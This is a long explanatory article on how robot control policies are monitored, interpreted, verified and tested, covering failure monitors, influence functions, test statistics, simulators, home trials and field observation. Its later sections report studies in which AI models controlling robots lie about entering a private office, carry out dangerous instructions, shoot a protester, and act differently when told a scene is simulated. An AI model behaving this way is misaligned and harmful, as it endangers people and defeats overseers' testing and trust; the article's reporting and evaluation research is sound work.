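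In simulated tasks with π0.5, MIND caught 99 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of successful runs. A monitor that used all the raw activations caught 95 per cent, with false alarms in 6 per cent. On a physical arm, the main version of MIND did not do clearly better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, which were short because the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. A variant did better when the arm had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, catching 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm.

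MIND was much worse at identifying the type of failure than at detecting one. A language model turned MIND's record into a short written diagnosis, which gave the right type for 15 of 48 simulated OpenVLA failures and 3 of 8 failures on the real stove task. A simple mechanical rule did about as well in simulation. The researchers conclude that their list of concepts covered too few stages of the tasks.

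### What a close copy can miss

A sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations, and even a small error can make a robot fail. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's copy while simulated robots performed tasks. In a middle layer of OpenVLA, the success rate fell from 68 per cent to zero, even though the copy captured 99.9 per cent of the variation in the activations. With π0.5, the success rate stayed above 95 per cent in every layer they tried.

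Jin and colleagues think the difference comes from how the models produce movements. OpenVLA picks each part of an action from 256 fixed values, so a small error can make it pick the wrong one. When the robots failed, they had usually almost stopped moving. The camera image then stopped changing, so nothing prompted the policy to move again.

Researchers can also replace activations to find out what a layer represents. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded π0.5's activations during one task and copied them into the last two layers of the part of the model that produces movement while the model was running in a different scene. The simulated robot followed the old task's path 99.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then tried this on a real arm after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials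 the arm went to the object's old position, where it sometimes closed its hand on nothing.

This suggests that those layers represent positions in space more than objects. It doesn't show that the robot normally ignores what it sees, since the copying overwrote much of the current image's contribution. Without the copied activations, the same arm went to the moved object. The effect was weaker in SmolVLA, at 52 per cent, and GR00T N1.5, at 57 per cent.

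### Which demonstrations caused this?

Features describe what a policy is doing but not where it learned to do it. One way to find out would be to remove a demonstration, train again and see what changes, but doing this for each of the 150 shirt demonstrations would take 150 rounds of training. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. For a demonstration z and some quantity f that engineers care about,

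influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ).

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error on z, and H is the curvature of the training error, which measures how sharply that error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The product −H⁻¹∇ℓ gives the direction in which the weights would shift if z counted slightly more in training. Taking the dot product of that shift with the gradient ∇f gives the resulting change in f. Removing z from n demonstrations changes f by about −1/n times z's influence.

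Suppose a policy has one weight, the width to which it opens the gripper, and four demonstrations show widths of 4, 4, 4 and 8 centimetres. Training on half the squared error gives the average, 5. For the last demonstration, ∇ℓ is 5 − 8 = −3 and the curvature is 1, so its influence on the width is 3. The formula predicts that removing it will reduce the width by 3/4 = 0.75 centimetres. The true reduction is 1 centimetre, because the average of the other three is 4. With more demonstrations, each one matters less and the estimate gets closer to the true change.

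Robots add a complication because their success, which is what engineers care about, depends on physics as well as the model's weights. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by running the robot and recording the results. For every action in every run, it estimates how much a demonstration made that action more likely. The estimate counts for the demonstration if the run succeeded and against it if the run failed. Engineers can then drop the lowest-scoring demonstrations and retrain.

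In one test, a real robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. Both methods were equally common in the training data, but horizontal pulling appeared more often with a white background. When tested against white, the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and the top book fell. It succeeded in 44 per cent of 25 runs. CUPID gave low scores to demonstrations of horizontal pulling against white, and retraining without the low-scoring demonstrations raised success to 84 per cent. The researchers had introduced the misleading background clue themselves, but CUPID received only the recordings and the results.

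In another test, the robot could tuck a recycling bin away by sliding it or picking it up. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed sliding. When Agia and colleagues redistributed the weight inside the bin, a change the robot could not see, sliding stopped working and the policy failed every time. Policies retrained on CUPID's selections succeeded 84 to 88 per cent of the time because they picked the bin up more often.

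The demonstrations people judged to be better were not always more useful for training. On simulated tasks where each demonstration had a quality rating, a rival method selected higher-rated demonstrations than CUPID did, but the policies trained on CUPID's selections performed as well or better.

CUPID takes about as much computing as training the policy. It also scores each demonstration separately, so two nearly identical recordings may each look unimportant even though removing both would hurt performance. The scores are noisy with few runs, and on the hardest simulated task the ranking took 50 to 100 runs to settle. The real-robot datasets had only 120 to 160 demonstrations per task, so it is unclear how well CUPID would have worked for finding π0.7's air fryer recordings in a vastly larger collection. Engineers also have to see a failure before they can trace it, so CUPID would not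 have revealed the sliding problem if they had tested only the original bin.

### Comparing checkpoints

After an update, engineers can subtract the old weights from the new ones to see exactly how each weight changed. But they can infer little about behaviour from the size of the difference. In Block and colleagues' simulated walkers, almost identical weights produced very different walks. Comparing what the old and new networks represent may be more useful.

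Häon and colleagues compared a version of π0 before and after further training on the DROID recordings. For each neuron, they listed the 100 vocabulary entries it favoured most. Nearly all the largest changes involved entries that stand for movements, and the retrained model concentrated on a smaller set of them. Common words from the DROID instructions appeared only 1.2 times as often as before. These results suggest that training changed how the model produces movements more than how it represents words, but an engineer could not use them to predict what the robot would do with a particular shirt.

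Swann and colleagues followed features through several checkpoints of π0.5 as it trained on DROID. The features became active in a smaller share of recordings as training continued, which may mean that the policy was relying more on memorised scenes. But the researchers' classifier's median estimate of how likely a feature was to be general fell only from 0.190 after 10,000 training steps to 0.181 after 90,000. The researchers describe these shifts as subtle and call for more rigorous tests.

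Comparing checkpoints with autoencoders can show differences that don't come from the policy. When Ahmed and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same OpenVLA policy from different random starts, 81 to 83 per cent of the named features matched. If engineers train a new autoencoder for each checkpoint, nearly a fifth of the named features might therefore differ even if the policy has not changed. They could reuse the old autoencoder, but it might miss patterns the update created.

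Neither Häon and colleagues nor Swann and colleagues used a comparison to predict a specific change in behaviour. Garg and colleagues' robot, which picked things up when told to push them, would be a good test case.

### Proving what a network cannot do

Formal verification can prove that a statement holds for every input in a chosen range, including those nobody has tested. Suppose that a small network sets a robot's speed v from a distance reading d in metres:

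v = max(0, 2d − 2) − max(0, 2d − 3).

The robot stands still at readings up to 1 metre, moves faster as the reading rises to 1.5 metres, and keeps a constant speed beyond that. Each max(0, …) is a ReLU, a common building block of neural networks. If d is at most 1, then 2d − 2 and 2d − 3 are both zero or negative, so both terms are 0 and v is 0. This proves that the network commands a stop at every reading up to 1 metre.

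Larger networks are harder to check because each ReLU has two states, either passing its input on or outputting zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear formula that a computer can check quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is 4 for the network above and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for one with 300 ReLUs.

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) how to avoid checking most of these combinations. Their program lets the input and output of a ReLU disagree temporarily, then repairs the disagreement. It considers the ReLU's two states separately only if these repairs aren't enough. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a later paper on extending the method, says this step is often unnecessary. Katz and colleagues tested their program on the networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. These networks had 300 ReLUs each and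 were about ten times larger than those that earlier methods could analyse.

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete. Anyone can confirm a counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. This result describes the worst case, so a network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. Newer tools can handle much larger networks than ACAS Xu's, mainly for narrow questions about small changes to one input. But π0.5 has about 3 billion weights and OpenVLA about 7 billion. Both also contain smoother functions than ReLUs, so Katz and colleagues' method doesn't apply to them directly.

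Even a complete proof would cover only the network. If the sensor misses a glass door, the robot in the example above will drive into it even though the proof is correct.

Camera images make this worse. To prove that a shirt-folding robot never closes its gripper on a child's hand, engineers would need an exact description of every image that contains a child's hand. If they could write one, they would have far less need for a learned policy. They would also need a mathematical model of how the cloth, the arm and the child move, because harm usually results from a series of movements. A proof about one checkpoint also doesn't automatically apply to the next, which is a serious problem for a fleet that keeps learning while it works.

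### Do a robot's written plans explain its movements?

Some VLAs write a plan before they move, such as "grasp the left sleeve, then fold it to the centre". Reading these plans would be much easier than studying activations. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes how engineers train such models to produce a written plan and then a series of actions. This teaches the network to write plausible plans and make plausible movements, but it doesn't guarantee that the plan determines the movement. The paper calls a mismatch between the written plan and the physical result an "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap".

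A plan can also match the movement without explaining it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model produces the action. It notes that researchers who consider the second kind usually check only whether the action is broadly consistent with the text. This is weak evidence, as Xing and colleagues' arm shows. Under its usual camera view, a plan naming the instructed task would have matched the arm's movements, even though the arm was largely responding to the camera angle.

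Engineers can learn more by editing the robot's written plan and changing nothing else. If they change "left sleeve" to "right sleeve" and the robot still folds the left one, the plan was not controlling that choice. If the robot switches sleeves, the plan had some influence in that situation, though perhaps not in others.

Text may also not have the effect a reader would expect. Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 instructions that began with "do not" and then named a task. The model completed the forbidden task in 29 of 30 simulated runs.

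### Finding a feature and knowing when it will matter

These tools have already helped engineers find and fix faults, which is the best reason for optimism. Agia and colleagues nearly doubled the success rate on the bookshelf task without having to work out which weights were responsible. The research is also very new. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which examines π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, reports finding no earlier study that systematically traced how changes in wording affect a VLA's internal computation. Internal activity has also helped researchers forecast emergent misalignment in chatbots, so engineers may be able to make useful predictions from inside a robot's model.

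Finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it. Grant and colleagues could identify with over 99 per cent accuracy, from the late layers of several VLAs, which kind of instruction a robot had received, even in models whose behaviour often barely depended on the instruction. Removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of cases, probably because several features carry the same concept. But in most layers of the part of π0.5 that produces movement, at least 40 per cent of removals cut the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. An engineer who removes a feature linked to tugging at the basket might therefore change nothing, or might stop the robot from folding shirts.

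The sceptics have the stronger case on predicting behaviour that nobody has seen. Once engineers have seen the robot tug at the basket, they can look for the demonstrations that encouraged the tugging and build an alarm for it. Before then, they have no reason to pick the relevant feature out of thousands, and MIND would not report it unless basket-tugging was already on its list of concepts. Even a correctly named feature matters only when something in front of the camera activates it, and engineers would have to know in advance what that will be.

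## How much can laboratory tests establish?

Engineers can't work out a policy's behaviour from its weights, so they run the robot and count what happens. This works well for common events. If a robot drops one shirt in ten, a few hundred rollouts will show it. But if it does something dangerous once in 10,000 rollouts, most tests will end before that happens, and their results won't distinguish the robot from a safer one.

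### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a robot fails with probability p on each rollout, and that the rollouts don't affect one another. The chance of n rollouts in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can ask how large p could be before a clean record becomes less than 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n.

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 clean rollouts, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean rollouts. At five minutes each, one robot running day and night would need 104 days, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 rollouts.

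Most published tests are far smaller. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the study that pooled experience from up to 96 robots, reports 98.3 per cent success at packing phones, or two failures in 120 trials. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.2 to 5.9 per cent. For a factory that packs 1,000 phones a day, that could mean anywhere from about 2 to 59 failures a day.

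The same trials are enough to show that the robots improved. Before the fleet training, the robots failed 25 of 120 trials, which gives an interval of roughly 14 to 29 per cent for the failure rate, well above the interval after training. In flower arrangement, however, failures fell from two to one, which could easily be chance.

These intervals also assume that every trial is independent. The researchers split the 120 trials equally between two robots, and if one of them had a slightly loose gripper, all 60 of its trials would share the fault. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials on each robot and ρ is the correlation between the results of two trials on the same robot. With m = 60 and a correlation of only 0.05, the 120 trials provide about as much information as 30 independent ones. Engineers would learn little about a third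 robot by running more trials on the same two.

### 275 million miles without a death

Cars show how quickly these numbers grow when the failure is rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out the mileage in *Driving to Safety* (2016). People driving in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car's rate is no higher, its makers would need

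n = −ln(0.05) / rate = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving all day, every day, at an average of 25 miles an hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so this would take about 12.5 years.

The test is also hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. A car twice as safe would have a 22 per cent chance. Measuring the death rate instead would take even longer. To estimate it to within 20 per cent, the makers would need to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

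Less serious events take less driving to measure, because they happen more often. Kalra and Paddock used a figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate no higher than that. This is a good reason to measure injuries and minor crashes first, but a low rate of minor crashes doesn't prove a low rate of deaths. A new kind of driver could have few minor crashes and still make a rare, fatal mistake that people don't make.

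### One version under one set of conditions

The calculation holds only if p stays the same throughout the test. If the makers of the 100 cars install new software every month, each version covers about 1.8 million miles. A month without a death would show only that the version's death rate was less than about 150 times the human rate.

Engineers can still carry some evidence over from one version to the next. Tests of the motors, the force limit and the emergency stop remain valid if the update changes only the policy's weights and the tests did not depend on how the policy moved the robot. Engineers can also reuse their test scenes and scoring rules. Old results on the policy's behaviour are harder to reuse. One method counts each old result as a fraction of a new one, so 1,000 rollouts of the old checkpoint with 10 failures might count as 100 rollouts with one failure. But someone has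 to choose the fraction, and the choice can be badly wrong if it assumes that the two versions behave alike. Garg and colleagues' robot, for example, began picking things up when told to push them.

Running the old and new checkpoints from the same starting positions gives direct evidence about the change. Suppose engineers try 100 positions and the checkpoints get different results from 12, with the new one doing worse in 10 and better in two. If neither were really better, a split that uneven would occur less than 4 per cent of the time. Two separate sets of 100 runs, with 10 failures in one and 18 in the other, would not have settled whether one checkpoint was better. Cloth never falls exactly the same way twice, however, so a shirt's starting positions can be matched only approximately.

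The robot's working conditions matter as much as its software version. If a laundry starts using the robot in dark rooms and on children's clothes, p changes even though the model's weights stay the same.

The tested version also includes the software around the policy. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong's report for the technology site eWeek, describes an experiment in which a language model, GPT-6 Astra, controlled real robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, the model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. With new software that let the same model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

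### Blinded trials

Experimenters can easily bias robot tests without meaning to. The person who resets a shirt between runs may lay it out a little more neatly when the new policy is about to be tested. If a team tests the old policy in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, the change in light from the window may determine which one scores better.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, used a method borrowed from medical trials to compare policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. Software chose at random which policy would control the robot next, and the person running the trial did not know which it was. The team ran about 1,800 rollouts on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. They found that policies trained first on many tasks were more successful and needed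 less data to learn new ones.

They usually ran each policy 50 times on each real task, which is a lot by the standards of the field. It is still too few to detect small differences. If two policies both succeed about half the time, the 95 per cent margin on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) ≈ 0.20,

or 20 percentage points. With 200 runs each, as in the institute's simulated tests, it is 10 points. A paper that claims a 5-point improvement from 20 runs of each policy has therefore shown very little.

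Choosing the best checkpoint creates another bias. Suppose engineers save ten checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 80 per cent, and run each one 50 times. By luck alone, the best of the ten will score about 89 per cent on average, which overstates the robot's ability by about nine points. Engineers can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint with one set of trials and measuring it with another.

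### Shared tests

A laboratory that tests its own policy on its own tasks decides what counts as a fair test. Several groups have therefore set up shared tests on real robots. In RoboArena (2025), people at seven universities chose a task, ran two policies on it without knowing which was which, and judged which did better. More than 600 comparisons produced a ranking of seven policies. Letting many people choose the tasks brings in situations that a single team might not think of. However, the ranking doesn't show how often each policy fails.

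Policies from different laboratories use different camera names, colour orders and gripper scales. *XPolicyLab* (2026), which describes common software for connecting 42 policies to shared tests, warns that people who rewrite these connections by hand can change such conventions without noticing. A policy that receives red and blue swapped may fail for a reason unrelated to what it learned. The software also abandons a trial if the computer running the policy restarts partway through, because the policy loses its record of the attempt.

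Rankings from shared tests depend heavily on the conditions. *XPolicyLab* lists the ten policies with the best results as of August 2026 on RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks. The policy that ranked first in clean scenes succeeded 77.8 per cent of the time there, but only 1.9 per cent of the time in scenes with random variations, the worst result of the ten. π0.5 came third in clean scenes, with 70.7 per cent, and first by a wide margin in randomised ones, with 46.0 per cent.

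### Do simulators agree with real robots?

Testing a robot in simulation costs little and breaks nothing real. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, used a simulated humanoid to test nine language models on ten household and industrial tasks. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports that the best model completed 61 of its 100 scored attempts. In a separate simulated experiment with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they had been told it was fragile. A laboratory could run the same test with real dishes, but not thousands of times.

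The value of such a test depends on whether the simulator agrees with real trials. Xuanlin Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built simulated copies of two common robot set-ups and ran the same policies in both. They found a strong correlation between simulated and real success rates. They also proposed a measure of how badly a simulator gets the order of policies wrong. For each policy i, it takes the worst mistake that involves i:

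MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × (1 if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0).

R is the real success rate and N is the number of policies. MMRV stands for mean maximum rank violation, and a value of 0 means the policies are ranked in the right order.

An invented example shows why engineers need more than the correlation. Suppose three checkpoints succeed in 90, 80 and 40 per cent of real trials, and in 70, 75 and 30 per cent of simulated ones. The correlation is high, at 0.96, but the simulator ranks the second checkpoint above the first and underestimates the first's success rate by 20 points. The MMRV is (10 + 10 + 0)/3, or 6.7 points. Engineers could use this simulator to reject the third checkpoint, but not to estimate how many shirts a robot would drop in a laundry.

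Simulators have particular trouble with cloth and contact, which are difficult to describe in equations. A learned world model instead uses a neural network, trained on recordings, to generate the camera images likely to follow a robot's movements. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google's Gemini Robotics team (2025) adapted the company's video generator for this purpose and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of its robot-control policy. The team reports that the model accurately predicted how the versions would perform relative to one another, in both familiar and altered conditions.

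A learned world model, like the policy it tests, is less reliable in situations far from its training data. If no training recording shows a wet sleeve catching on the basket, the video the model generates may show the sleeve sliding free.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Testers can also follow laboratory rules when testing a robot outside the laboratory. In September 2026, the California robotics company Figure reported testing Helix 2.5, a neural network for its humanoid robot, in 30 homes around San Francisco. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed.

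Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules for Figure's test in 30 homes. Figure used one checkpoint per task in all the homes and chose it without using any results from the test. The company set the scoring rules beforehand and gave no partial credit. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, taking at most a minute per toy. A towel counted only if its four corners came within an inch of meeting. If a person stepped in for safety, the attempt counted as a failure.

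Figure calls this a zero-shot test, which usually means that a machine has not been trained for what it faces. This robot had trained on all three tasks, but in other places and with other objects. As Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains, Figure was testing whether it could do familiar chores in homes it had never entered.

The company compared two policies that trained on the same data for the three chores, with the same network design and settings. One had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of data on human behaviour, much of it video from smartphones and wearable cameras. The other had started from random weights. Blinded evaluators found that the policy trained on Index completed 56 per cent of its attempts, against 9 per cent for the other.

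Леви, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports 237 successes in 420 attempts, and a success rate of 8.3 per cent for the other policy. Treating the attempts as independent gives an interval of about 52 to 61 per cent. But there were 14 attempts per home on average, and a narrow bedroom could cause several failures in the same home. If the correlation between attempts in one home were 0.1, the interval would widen to about 49 to 64 per cent. Both intervals are far above the other policy's rate, which is strong evidence that the human recordings helped, provided that the company's figures are right. Those figures have had no independent peer review, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*.

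The absolute rate is harder to interpret. Scoring only complete tasks is strict, because one small failure makes the whole attempt a failure. A robot that picked up each toy successfully 96 per cent of the time would clear a room of 14 toys only 56 per cent of the time, since 0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56. It would be more useful than its score suggests if the owner didn't mind picking up the occasional missed toy. But the score doesn't distinguish badly folded towels from attempts stopped for safety.

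Thirty homes in one part of California are also not a random sample of the homes where people might use the robot. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Still, the thirty-home trial is a much better test of how a fixed policy copes with new rooms than a demonstration video is, and other companies could copy its design.

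### Predicting success from the amount of data

So far, engineers have mostly had to run each policy to find out how good it is, though some researchers have had success predicting this.

Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran policies more than 15,000 times on real robots. They varied the number of environments, objects and demonstrations in the training data, then tested each policy in new places with new objects. The gap between a policy's score and a perfect score followed a rough power law,

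gap ≈ c × N^(−α),

where N is the number of training environments or objects, and c and α are numbers fitted to the results. More demonstrations in the same environment stopped helping after a while, but new environments and objects kept helping.

An engineer who has measured the gap at 4, 8 and 16 environments can estimate it at 32 before collecting the data. Lin and colleagues used their findings to plan data collection for two more tasks. Four people collected the data in an afternoon, and the resulting policies succeeded about 90 per cent of the time in new environments.

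The law also implies that further gains in reliability take many more environments. If α were 0.5, halving the gap would take four times as many environments, and cutting it from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would take 100 times as many. Nobody knows whether the law holds that far, because checking a 1 per cent gap takes hundreds of rollouts for each policy.

A scaling law predicts average performance. A company can use one to predict that a policy trained in 32 kitchens will fail about one time in ten in new ones, but not which kitchens will cause the failures or what the robot will do when it fails.

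### Finding weak spots without running the robot

Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues (2025) try to predict where a policy will fail in *Predictive Red Teaming*. Red teaming means looking deliberately for ways to make a system fail, and it normally requires running the robot in one awkward situation after another. Majumdar and colleagues replace most of that work with edited photographs, in the following steps:

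1. They record camera images while the robot works in ordinary conditions.
2. An image-generating model edits these recordings to change one thing at a time, such as the lighting, the objects in the background or the position of the target.
3. A detector built for that particular policy checks how unusual each edited image is compared with what the policy normally handles.
4. The software predicts a success rate for each kind of change from how many of the edited images look abnormal to the detector.

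The researchers then created twelve such conditions in reality and ran more than 500 trials. On average, the predicted success rate differed from the real one by less than 19 percentage points. The predictions are too inaccurate to justify promising a customer 95 per cent success, but accurate enough to separate a change that hardly matters from one that ruins the policy, and so to decide what to test or fix first. Part of the error comes from the limited number of real trials. With around 40 per condition, chance alone would put a measured rate off by about six points on average when the true rate is 50 per cent.

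The predictions helped the team improve the policy. After the team collected more demonstrations in the conditions the software had marked as difficult and trained the policy further, it succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions.

Engineers can use edited images to identify a harmful change before any robot has encountered it, which partly answers the objection that they can find only the failures they have already seen. They still have to think of the kind of change to test. The images also show only what the robot sees at the start, so they are less useful for predicting problems that develop through touch, such as a wet sleeve that stretches halfway through a fold.

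### Safe in text, unsafe with a robot

All of these methods use the robot, a simulated robot or at least the robot's camera images. Testing only what a model writes would be much cheaper, and engineers might hope to do this now that some robots run on general-purpose language models. In these robots, a model such as Anthropic's Claude receives camera images and issues movement commands, although nobody trained it specifically to control robots.

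In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) checked whether results from text tests carry over to controlling a robot. They worked largely within a research fellowship programme run by Anthropic, and tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. In one version of each scenario, the model read a description and wrote what it would do. In the other, it controlled a simulated robot in the same situation.

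In text, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, despite knowing or suspecting that it had.

From 100 runs each, the 95 per cent intervals are about 21 to 40 per cent for the knife and 52 to 72 per cent for the office. These describe the simulated scenarios and nothing wider. Bhamidipaty and colleagues caution that they designed the experiments to bring out failures, so the counts are not real-world rates. The rate of harm in a home would be

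(how often the situation arises) × (how often the robot fails in it),

and the experiment measures only the second factor, in a simulation. If a request that could end with a toddler holding a knife came up once in a million tasks, a failure rate of 30 per cent would mean three such events in ten million tasks. No laboratory test can supply the first factor.

Good results in staged scenes do not prove that a robot is safe. *SayDo* (2026) compares what six models say in chat with what they do in eleven simulated robot tasks, and it warns readers not to treat a high score as evidence that a model is safe to deploy on robots.

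In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison and then repeated it on a physical robot. They measured how often seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refused five dangerous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, a power bank in a pot of water or a screwdriver in a toaster.

| How the model received the task | Refused |
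|---|---|
| A user asks for instructions in text | 73% |
| Text, with the model told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Model writes a program for the simulated robot | 25% |
| Model sees images and positions the gripper | 19% |
| The same, with a list naming the objects | 18% |
| Model sees images and sets the joint angles | 19% |

The two studies emphasise different causes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues stress that the models misunderstood their surroundings, which better vision might fix. Sun and colleagues argue that missing information cannot be the whole explanation, because naming the objects for the models made no difference. Given the same list of objects, the models refused to put the power bank in water in 68 of 70 text samples but in none of the 35 simulated trials. Even with so few trials, the rule of three puts the underlying refusal rate in simulation below about 9 per cent.

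The transcripts from the real robot support both explanations. The most common problem was misidentifying the object, as when GPT-6 Sol mistook a doll for a bag. But better cameras would not have helped in other cases. Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and the ammonia in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour them together in 18 of those 21. In the 174 runs where a model went ahead with the burner, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cite these dangers in text.

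Models were sometimes safer when controlling the robot than when answering in text. When a user asked for instructions on stabbing a doll, both Claude models complied every time, but models controlling the robot refused the doll task more often than any other. An engineer could not have predicted the robot results by subtracting a fixed amount from the text results.

The simulator was a much better guide to how often models would refuse on the real arm. When positioning the gripper, six of the models refused 19 per cent of the time in simulation and 18 per cent of the time in 612 real trials. When three of them set the joint angles, they refused 31 per cent of the time in simulation and 41 per cent in reality. Part of that difference came from GPT-6 Astra, which refused half of its real toaster trials because it "cannot verify that the toaster is unplugged and cool", a reason it never gave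 in simulation.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Language models pose a problem that crash-test engineers don't face, because a model may behave differently if something reveals that it is being tested. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) had five models control a simulated robot that carried a gun and had to deliver a package. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, while three of the models never shot anyone.

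In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker. According to the Romanian news report *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot*, GPT-5.6 shot the attacker in seven of ten runs when its only instruction was to deliver the package, and in one of ten when the researchers told it the events were simulated. If telling it this had made no difference, a gap this large would have appeared by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

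A test can therefore give a misleadingly good result even when the scene is realistic and the sample is large. Sun and colleagues expect awareness of being tested to increase refusals, so the refusal rates they measured, 18 and 19 per cent, would be lower in ordinary use. More trials would not correct this, because each would contain the same clue that it was a test.

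## How are learning machines observed in the field?

Field observation is the systematic study of how a machine behaves in ordinary use. Unlike laboratory tests, it can show how often dangerous situations arise in real homes and reveal situations that nobody thought to stage. Companies do part of this work with recordings from their own machines. Regulators, researchers and passers-by do the rest, usually without access to the policy.

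### Studying machines as biologists study animals

In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) argue that this kind of study should become its own science. The paper's 23 authors include computer scientists, biologists and economists. They point out that the people who study intelligent machines are mostly those who built them, and who tend to measure whether a machine does its job. Biologists study an animal by combining knowledge of its body with observation of its habitat, and Rahwan and colleagues think machines need the same combination.

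One argument for observing learning machines in the field is that companies keep their models and data secret, so outsiders can often see only the inputs and outputs. The argument would hold even without this secrecy, because a machine's behavior also depends on the people and other machines it meets. A laundry's staff, for example, might learn to give a folding robot only the shirts it folds well. Its success rate would rise without any change to its weights, and nobody could discover why by studying the network.

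The paper therefore recommends the methods of the behavioural sciences, such as randomised experiments and statistics on whole populations of machines. Observers can follow one machine through different conditions or compare several machines under the same conditions.

### Four questions about a car that stops

In a 2023 study, Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage of self-driving cars from 70 YouTube videos, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). In one scene, a family of four is waiting to cross an American street. A self-driving car slows down, and the parents wave it on. The car stops next to them for 11 seconds, then starts moving just as they step into the road, and they jump back. The cars often stop for no obvious reason, and other people can't tell whether they are giving way,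 which the researchers called the halting problem.

Rahwan and colleagues borrow four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a biologist who shared a 1973 Nobel Prize for founding the study of animal behaviour. All four apply to the halting car, though the answers below are only possibilities.

Mechanism means what makes the car stop at that moment. The car may have detected an obstacle, or it may have found no path that keeps enough distance from people. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) notes that robots in crowds freeze because they can't find such a path. The mechanism includes the cameras and brakes as well as the policy.

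Development is how the car acquired the habit. An engineer may have written a rule to stop when in doubt, the policy may have learned the habit from cautious drivers, or a recent update may have introduced it.

Function concerns what keeps the car's habit of stopping in use. A stationary car seldom runs into anything, so a company judged mainly on its crashes has little reason to remove the habit, even though it delays the drivers behind the car.

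Evolution concerns the history of the stopping habit before this car existed. Early test cars carried a driver who could take over after a stop, so stopping was a sensible default. Later cars may have inherited that default even though they carry no driver. Rahwan and colleagues observe that machines differ from animals here because a software update can copy one car's new behaviour to millions of others at once.

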